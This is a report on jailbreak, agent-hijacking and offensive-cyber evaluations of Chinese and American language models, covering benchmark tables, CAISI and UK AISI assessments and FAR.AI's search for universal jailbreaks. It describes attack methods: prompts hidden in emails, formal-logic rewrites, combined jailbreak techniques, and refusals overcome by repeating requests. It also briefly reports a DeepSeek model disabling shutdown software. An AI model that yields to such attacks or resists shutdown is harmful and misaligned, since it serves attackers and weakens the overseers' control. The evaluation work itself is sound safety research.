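| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US, closed | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US, open | 88.0 | 99.8 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | US, closed | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | US, open | 47.0 | 98.3 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 61.0 |
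| Grok 4 Fast | US, closed | 23.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US, closed | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 70.4 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | China, open | 11.1 | 83.1 | 61.1 | 51.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | US, closed | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US, open | 2.0 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 47.8 | 95.0 |
| Grok 3 mini | US, closed | 0.0 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 47.4 | 98.0 |

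The paper's main tables shorten the names of several of these models, to "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" for example, but its appendix shows that they were the companies' smaller, cheaper versions. Qwen3.5 therefore outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and the results provide no direct evidence about the flagship models.

Differences in PAIR scores account for most of the ranking. They range from 0 to 99, while seven of the eleven models score above 94 on Jailbroken. Open and closed models both appear near the top and near the bottom, as do Chinese and American ones. A model's generation predicts its rank better. Anthropic's small model rose from 70.5 to 98.5 between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Google's open Gemma rose from 48.0 to 73.6 between its third and fourth generations. R1 scored about the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year before that version of R1.

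### Testing the Qwen3.5 result

Five Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 4 to 122 billion parameters, averaged 98.6 to 99.5 on the three attack sets. Deniz and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own machines and closed models through their providers, leaving any provider filters on. Those filters may have helped Claude and GPT-5 mini, but they cannot explain the Qwen scores because the Qwen models did not run through a provider.

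Alibaba may have trained the models on these particular attacks. The three attacks and the requests had all been public since 2023. PAIR writes new prompts each time, so a model could not have memorised them, but it could have learned to recognise their style. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is possible. It sent eight open-weight models the same harmful requests plainly and under eleven known attacks. On average, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. One explanation Maple and colleagues offer is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model might do worse against an attack in an unfamiliar style.

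Over-refusal explains some of Qwen's score but probably not most of it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 43% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, about half as many as Claude Haiku 4.5. But gpt-oss-120b answered 15% and was easier to jailbreak than Qwen. Across all the models, the correlation between jailbreak robustness and willingness to answer harmless requests was −0.39, so one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other.

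OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged the answers, and a second judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave almost identical scores across the whole suite (a correlation of 0.985). A lenient judge would have helped every model. However, the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer could make reasoning models in particular look safer than they are. A model that used up its tokens on reasoning would never reach a harmful answer, and both judges would probably call the result safe.

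Whether this happened to Qwen3.5 is unknown, but some of its other scores are strange. On a privacy test that reminded models not to disclose personal data, the five Qwen3.5 models scored between 61% and 89%, while the 15 other models listed all scored 100%. A model cut off before it had refused might fail such a test. Qwen3.5's jailbreak robustness score also rises from 62.8 for the 2-billion-parameter version to 98.6 for the 4-billion one. However, R1 also writes long reasoning, and the same limit did not give it a high score.

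There is little independent evidence on Qwen3.5's robustness. *Cross-Model Assessment Results*, from a little-known security tester, gives the largest Qwen3.5 model a breach rate of 1.9% over 422 attacks, compared with 7.1% for R1 and 13.1% for the older Qwen3-235B. Many of those attacks tried to extract hidden prompts or hijack agents rather than jailbreak the model. The test also found gpt-oss-120b easier to breach than R1, the opposite of aiXamine's result. Both tests found Qwen3.5 unusually resistant, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also resisted well in government tests. The evidence suggests that Qwen3.5 withstands well-known attacks, though the length limit may have exaggerated its margin.

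### Human raters and other languages

Most of these benchmarks use English prompts and automated graders. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used human raters and two languages. Its 363 scenarios, written by 26 red-teamers, covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, and translators put both into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers per language rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, which is a low threshold.

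| Model | English ASR | Spanish ASR | Overall ASR | Previous model, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 14.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 31.2% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 38.6% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 50.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 62.4% |

The two American models were the most robust in both languages. Mistral's European model did worse than Alibaba's in English but slightly better in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, and the Spanish-language raters may have been more lenient, but uniform leniency alone can't explain the results because it would have lowered every model's rate, and Qwen Omni's rose in Spanish.

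Role-play attacks had 0.45 times the odds of success in Spanish that they had in English. Ford and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training based mainly on English feedback. But a model trained to recognise manipulation in English ought to be easier to manipulate in Spanish, so this explanation does not fit the result very well. The translated prompts may have been less persuasive.

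*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu, with GPT-4o as the grader. It used 200 HarmBench requests and two attacks, one that rewrites the request as formal logic and one that uses a ready-made adversarial prompt earlier researchers had tuned on GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in English for four of the six models, with the range across all ten languages in brackets.

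| Model | Plain request | Formal logic | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 (1.5–6.0) | 6.0 (2.5–29.5) | 0.0 (0.0–47.5) |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 (3.0–8.0) | 61.0 (44.0–65.0) | 15.0 (5.0–82.0) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 (4.0–49.5) | 66.5 (27.0–66.5) | 47.5 (23.5–92.0) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 (2.0–39.5) | 59.5 (27.5–63.0) | 99.5 (71.0–99.5) |

These results give little support to the idea that English-only testing is unfair to Chinese developers, who may do more of their safety training in Chinese. The adversarial prompt succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 92.0% of the time in Chinese, not much less than in English, and the logic attack worked equally well in both languages.

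English tests appear to overstate Claude's robustness. The adversarial prompt never worked on Sonnet 4 in English, but it worked 45% of the time in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Sonnet 4's lead over Qwen on this attack shrank from 99.5 percentage points in English to 47 in Chinese. GPT-4o was also much weaker in some languages, failing 82% of the time in Bengali. The two open models in the table are older and smaller than today's, so the study is better evidence about the effect of language than about current differences between developers.

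### Why the rankings disagree

The same pair of models can be far apart on one benchmark and level, or in the opposite order, on another.

| Models compared | One result | A conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B | FORTRESS risk: 74 and 21 | Cisco ASR: 100% and 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | FORTRESS risk: 74 and 47 | aiXamine safe answers: 51.8% and 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 | aiXamine safe answers: 51.8% and 73.2% | HELM HarmBench safety: 0.47 and 0.40 |

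Some of these conflicts arise because the benchmarks tested different versions under one name. aiXamine tested the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 and the Fast version of Grok 4. Results also depend on the type of attack. GPT-4o resisted FORTRESS's fixed prompts far better than R1 did, but PAIR jailbroke it 95% of the time, so its advantage disappeared. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 Turbo with DeepSeek's distilled models.

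Differences in grading are a more obvious possible explanation, and they can change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B and graded the answers in three ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages was the best attack when answers were graded by searching for refusal phrases (96.0% success) and the worst when a language model checked whether they were specific and convincing (2.7%). Many of the supposed successes were just translations of the request back into English.

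The order of the models was much more stable. Averaging the eight attacks in the same data gives these success rates:

| Grader | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Language model checking specific content | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Llama 2 is the most robust model and Vicuna the least under every grader, but the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 shrinks from 29 points under one grader to 3 under another. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only three models, but it implies that a benchmark's ranking is more reliable than the size of its gaps, and that subtracting one benchmark's score from another's is meaningless.

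The choice of prompts may matter most. In Ford and colleagues' statistical model, differences between prompts explained more of the variation in jailbreak success than differences between AI models did. A prompt one standard deviation more effective than average multiplied the odds of success by about 5.7. Two benchmarks with equally careful graders could therefore rank the same models differently because they use different prompts.

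## Government evaluations by the US and UK institutes

CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both keep some of their tests of frontier models private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. They have also tested closed American models with the provider's outer filters switched off, which outside testers can rarely do. But when evaluating Chinese models, they have mostly used this access to compare capabilities, not resistance to misuse.

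CAISI published jailbreak results for Chinese models in September 2025 and July 2026. In the first evaluation, the most robust DeepSeek model complied with nearly every malicious request when attacked with jailbreaks. In the second, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), refused most malicious cyber requests even when attacked with jailbreaks.

### DeepSeek's models in September 2025

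CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the other six covered areas such as security and political censorship.

For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the "U.S. reference models". CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did no better.

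*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges instead of averages. With public jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek's models produced detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. The 94% for R1-0528 falls just outside DeepSeek's range, so the two sets of figures may cover different requests or use different scoring, but the gap is about the same size in both.

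The 94% is firmer evidence than the 8%. Anyone can copy a public jailbreak, so a model that fails against one is vulnerable even to attackers with very little skill. The 8% applies only to attackers who copy a known method, and a skilled attacker who adapts to the model might do much better, as happened in CAISI's earlier hijacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The choice of jailbreak also affects DeepSeek's score. In the FlagEval study, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the same version of R1 only 39.6% of the time. V3.1 was somewhat more robust than R1-0528 in that study, whereas CAISI found the opposite. CAISI's 94% measures one kind of attack on one set of requests and is not a fixed property of the model.

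The choice of attack also helps explain why CAISI found a larger gap than Cisco. Cisco used an algorithm that searched for a working prompt for each request, and found R1 only 14 points worse than GPT-4o. CAISI reused a known technique and found a gap of 86 points. Much of the American advantage in CAISI's test may come from resistance to attacks already in circulation, although the American models were also newer than the ones Cisco tested.

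### Whether openness explains the gap

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights. That can be true only of the open-weight models, which are DeepSeek's three and gpt-oss, because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed. Any filters around the closed models could have lowered the American average, while DeepSeek's models had only the safeguards trained into their weights.

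DeepSeek had given a similar explanation for such gaps. Its *DeepSeek-R1* paper says that open models, including its own and Alibaba's Qwen, are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because they lack a "risk control system" when users run them locally. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 with this system rejected 79.8% of requests overall, compared with 87.3% for OpenAI's o1. By that account, R1 is fairly close to o1 when hosted by DeepSeek but much weaker when hosted by others.

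It matters whether the 8% average included gpt-oss, because gpt-oss is an American model with open weights, so comparing it with R1-0528 would hold openness constant. CAISI's announcement does not list the models behind the average, but its wording suggests that gpt-oss was included, because CAISI uses "reference model" for the small GPT-5-mini as well as for the leading American models.

If the 8% average covered all four American models equally, gpt-oss could have complied with at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused everything. Ticong's range would put it at 12% or less. In either case, gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, would be at least 62 points below DeepSeek's best model. Openness could then explain only a small part of the difference, and outside filters even less. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, comparing 94% with 8% cannot separate the effect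 of openness from that of country.

Other tests of gpt-oss have given conflicting results on its robustness. Even if its low score in CAISI's test were confirmed, that would show only that OpenAI's open model was much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. One developer from each country is too few to establish a national pattern.

DeepSeek R1's weakness was probably avoidable too. Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Huawei was assessing its own model, but the project suggests that a Chinese company thought further training could make R1 more robust.

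### The twelvefold gap in agent hijacking

CAISI also tested agents, models that can use tools such as email and a web browser. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow hijacking instructions hidden in their data as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

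This result is separate from the jailbreak figures, although those rates, 94% and 8%, also differ by a factor of about 12. A ratio does not give the absolute risk, since a factor of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. Ticong gives one pair of underlying figures, with R1 trying to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and American models in 4%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none. DeepSeek's agents often completed the user's task without being diverted, but they failed far too often to be trusted with a mailbox.

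Robustness built into a model's weights is more valuable against hijacking than against jailbreaks. A person who wants harmful help from an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A company that runs an agent on the same model would likely be the victim of a hijacking, so it has no reason to weaken that robustness. For firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which run Chinese models on behalf of customers, the hijacking results may be the more relevant part of CAISI's evaluation.

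Hijacking remains a problem for American models too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, and CAISI and UK AISI helped analyse the data. Participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and hijacked every model at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

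Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. If testers reuse attacks that succeeded against less robust models, those attacks will tend to fail against more robust ones and exaggerate the difference in robustness. A fair test needs attacks developed against each model, an approach CAISI later took in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

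### Political framing and criticism

The DeepSeek evaluation had a political purpose from the start. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and in CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Lutnick concluded from the results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested models from only one foreign developer, so its results cannot support a claim that broad.

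Supporters of restrictions quickly took up the findings. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". A similar comparison appears in the House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026, where the chairmen's foreword opens with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks.

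In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and openly opposes built-in restrictions, so the view is hardly neutral. Hartford nonetheless accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with extensive safety tuning, and attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on safety. The essay's main objections concern what CAISI compared and how readers would understand the result.

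CAISI tested one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the objection that it tested no other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, is wrong. But one is too few for a good comparison. Mistral's models did badly in several of the benchmarks described earlier, and including one would have shown whether DeepSeek was unusual among open-weight developers or only weaker than OpenAI. Hartford elsewhere calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If gpt-oss was in CAISI's jailbreak average, the low rate contradicts that description, at least for the technique CAISI used.

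Hartford also complains that CAISI did not test older American models. Testing them would have been useful, because DeepSeek's distilled models scored close to GPT-3.5 in Wu and colleagues' tests, which suggests a lag in safety work rather than a difference specific to China. It would not have changed the practical finding, though, since a developer choosing a model in September 2025 would have chosen among current ones.

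Hartford argues, correctly, that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, which makes errors in the request set or the grading hard to detect. But developers can train on public tests or report only the ones that suit them. CAISI (2026) found an example of selective reporting in capability tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. On a suite that CAISI fixed in advance and that included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind.

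Another objection, from Hartford, is that the evaluation confused the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the risk of running the downloaded weights, which does not. Hartford is right about the difference, but it doesn't affect the jailbreak and hijacking results. A self-hosted agent can still give a user's password to an attacker, even if it sends nothing to DeepSeek.

CAISI's later publications are some evidence against a simple bias against Chinese models in its measurements. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. By May 2026, it had found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and performance. Two months later, it published favourable robustness results for GLM-5.2. The political framing is a good reason to discount officials' conclusions, but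 it does not explain an 86-point gap in the measurements.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The assessment describes CAISI's misuse tests in more detail than the 2025 announcement. The tests also covered Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

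| Test | Method | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, asked plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, both ways |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, asked plainly and with public jailbreaks | Answered more than the US models and fewer than the other Chinese ones |
| Exploit development | 10 long tasks with tools, up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
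| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks, over 4 malicious tasks and 3 channels | No successful hijackings |
| Hijacking with adaptive attacks | Automated search on 1 task and 1 channel, repeated 5 times | Held out longer than other open-weight models but less long than US closed models |

The 30 cyber requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits and malicious payloads, sabotage, and evading common defences. Each was a single message that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI specified the purpose because much cyber work is dual-use. Security professionals also write exploits, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to them.

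CAISI first sent each model the plain requests, then tested it with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is a fairer comparison than using one jailbreak for every model, since a single jailbreak might work against one developer's training and not another's. It also reflects what a real attacker could do by trying each jailbreak on a list found online.

Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can overstate an attack's success, however. Suppose each jailbreak worked on 10% of requests, with independent results. The average jailbreak would succeed on three of 30 requests, but the most successful of the 30 would typically succeed on about seven, an apparent rate of 23%. In its hijacking test, CAISI avoided this problem by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. If the jailbreak test lacked that precaution, its results may overstate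 GLM-5.2's already low compliance.

The small number of requests is a more serious limitation. One answer changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points. A model that complied with three of 30 requests would have a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. A test of this size can distinguish GLM-5.2 from a model like R1-0528, which complied almost every time, but it cannot reliably rank two models that both refuse most requests.

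CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were, because a model can agree to help but provide little of use. It prepared a rubric of relevant keywords for each question and scored the answer by the percentage it contained. Jailbreaks often lowered GLM-5.2's scores in both cyber and biology. Even with the best public cyber jailbreak, its answers tended to be less informative than its answers to plain requests.

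Keywords are only a rough sign of danger because an answer can contain the right terms and still be wrong. CAISI did not assess accuracy in the biology test. The measure is still better than counting compliant answers alone.

The drop in detail under attack also resembles the MLCommons results. Like the models there, GLM-5.2 may have learned to recognise the style of public jailbreaks, which would not protect it against unfamiliar ones, or the jailbreaks may have distracted it from the question. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek V4-Pro, even though that model refused the same kinds of request when asked directly. CAISI did not publish an adaptive jailbreak test that would show whether GLM-5.2 is similarly vulnerable.

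CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking, first with public attacks and then with adaptive ones. In the first test, agents worked in a simulated office where invented emails, calendar events and documents could carry the attacker's instructions. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the second test, an automated system kept searching for stronger attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This is the most favourable evidence on a Chinese model's resistance to adaptive attacks in the government evaluations, although it covers only one malicious task delivered through one channel.

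### Exploit development without a jailbreak

GLM-5.2 refused malicious cyber requests but worked on developing exploits, which seems inconsistent. The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then uses tools over many turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted the messages each model completed before the model or a filter around it stopped the work.

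The difference is that the 30 misuse requests state a malicious purpose, while an exploit task looks like ordinary security research. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". An attacker who does not state a malicious purpose may therefore not need a jailbreak.

CAISI distinguishes the coverage of a model's safeguards, which is the range of harmful requests the model refuses when asked plainly, from their robustness, which is how well those refusals hold up under attack. GLM-5.2 had good coverage of openly malicious cyber requests and resisted public jailbreaks for those requests, but its coverage did not extend to exploit development. A low attack success rate does not show how a model handles requests that its developer never trained it to refuse.

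GLM-5.2 did not refuse any task, but its output was considerably less powerful than that of the best American models. It reached 21.4% of the possible milestones on the full ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI measured these scores with the American models' outer filters switched off.

### Filters around the American models only

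For the misuse tests, CAISI ran the publicly available versions of the American models with their filters, including any specialised classifiers for subjects such as biology. It ran three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, from downloaded weights on its own servers with no added filters, so they had only the refusals trained into their weights.

Filters can make two equally well-trained models look very different. Suppose that a model would answer a share *m* of harmful requests and that a filter stops a share *b* of those answers. The share that reaches the user is

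*m*(1 − *b*)

A higher compliance rate for GLM-5.2 does not by itself mean that Z.ai trained it less thoroughly to refuse, because the measured rate also depends on any filter around the model. For example, if two hypothetical models would each answer 40% of harmful requests, and a filter stopped three-quarters of one model's answers, the measured rates would be 10% for that model and 40% for the other.

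The setup is reasonable for comparing what attackers can get in practice. An attacker using Claude has to get past Anthropic's filters, but can avoid provider filters by running GLM-5.2 on a private server. For attackers who do this, CAISI's results are a lower bound on the risk, as CAISI notes, because anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals. The comparison does not cover Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test and which may have filters.

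GLM-5.2 had no filter, so its high refusal rate on malicious cyber requests is good evidence of effective training. Its higher rate of answering biology questions has two possible explanations. Z.ai may have trained it less in this area, or the American models' biology filters may have stopped questions that the models themselves would have answered. Filters don't affect the comparison among GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which are all Chinese, open-weight and unfiltered. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models, so developers within China appear to differ for reasons other than country or openness.

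The assessment could not do the same for American developers, because its misuse tests included no American open-weight model. They compared closed, filtered American models with open, unfiltered Chinese ones. In this respect the assessment is less informative than the 2025 evaluation, which included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

CAISI could also have separated the effects by running the biology questions on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used for its capability tests. Those versions had the outer filters disabled and the trained refusals intact, so the results would have shown how much of the American advantage came from the weights.

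The capability tests do provide some evidence about exploit development. With filters off, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview all built exploits on ExploitBench and scored well above GLM-5.2. They must have done much of the work without refusing, so their trained refusals, like GLM-5.2's, did not prevent it. Where the public versions of American models block this kind of work, the filters are probably responsible for most of the difference. Z.ai can run such filters on its own service but not on weights that other people download.

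### Kimi K3 and offensive cyber work

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. This finding again concerns what the safeguards cover. The institutes were measuring how well Kimi K3 could carry out attacks, and they reported no jailbreaks or compliance rates.

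The evaluations used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

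The danger demonstrated is limited because the simulated network had weak security, a deliberately planted attack route and no defenders. Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network without human help, and its safeguards did not stop it.

Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared, so the institutes were probably testing a hosted version. They mention that the hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run. Any filters Moonshot had on that version did not stop the offensive work either. The Kimi K3 assessment may differ in this respect from the GLM-5.2 assessment, where there were certainly no filters.

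For the assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide their capabilities, and those models then attacked the network more successfully than Kimi K3. The assessment therefore does not show that American models have stronger trained refusals. As with exploit development, the clearest difference between the two countries' models is in the outer filters, which the public versions of the American models have.

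UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly describes tests of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, the analysis of software without its source code. The testers repeated the request a few times until the model complied.

On a hosted service, the provider could notice the repeated requests and close the account. UK AISI points out that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer close accounts, monitor use or withdraw the model.

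### Evaluations without a jailbreak test

Most of the institutes' published evaluations of Chinese models contain no jailbreak test, so they cannot show whether robustness improved between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2. The table lists what each measured.

| Models evaluated | Published | Jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Evidence on plain refusals of cyber work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | None reported |
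| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Never refused exploit development |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (UK AISI) | July 2026 | No | No | Few refusals, overcome by repetition |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | No | Safeguards did not stop the work |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (UK AISI) | December 2026 | No | No | No refusals |

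CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, political censorship and downloads. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 for misuse two months later, but only as a comparison for GLM-5.2. The V4 Pro evaluation itself contained no warning about jailbreaks, although FAR.AI reported near-total success in jailbreaking the model in the same month.

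The difference between R1-0528's 94% and GLM-5.2's low compliance does not show that Chinese models became far more robust in ten months, because the models come from different companies and CAISI does not present its 2026 cyber requests as a repeat of the 2025 test. CAISI could get much better evidence of a trend by using its private test sets to compare DeepSeek's successive models on the same requests.

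In the newest government evaluation, UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks, where it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither model finished the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers never needed a jailbreak.

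The gap in coverage is now more serious than it was in July, because missing refusals matter more when a model can carry out an attack. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models and had completed only a weakly defended network. The newer tests included real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got past these defences in some runs.

In October 2026, a non-governmental Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a test of whether the stronger controls hold up against jailbreaks.

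## Expert red-teaming and the cost of a universal jailbreak

Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried by December 2025. Evaluators therefore cannot rank the models by whether they can be jailbroken, and have begun to measure how many hours or dollars an attacker needs to find an attack that works repeatedly.

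Building a weapon or running a cyberattack requires answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little help. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, so the attacker has to find it only once.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find a weak one. A high jailbreak cost makes attackers more likely to give up or attract attention, but only if every capable model they can access is expensive to break.

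### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method and results in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested the closed flagship models of four American companies through the companies' APIs.

The attacks came from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a fictional document. Another 21 add supporting material, such as an invented persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 encode the request or turn it into an image, and the remaining 6 add a fixed follow-up message. The team wrote new versions instead of copying prompts because providers tend to block prompts that circulate widely.

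Software can combine these techniques in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that usually work well. The red-teamer did not tailor these 500 to any model or subject.

There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, without stating a purpose. The other half were less technical and openly harmful. When the team asked the four models to label the requests, they called all but one harmful or declined to answer, so their compliance under attack was not simply a failure to recognise danger.

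Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24. The team ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain. The early stages reject few effective combinations. A combination with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

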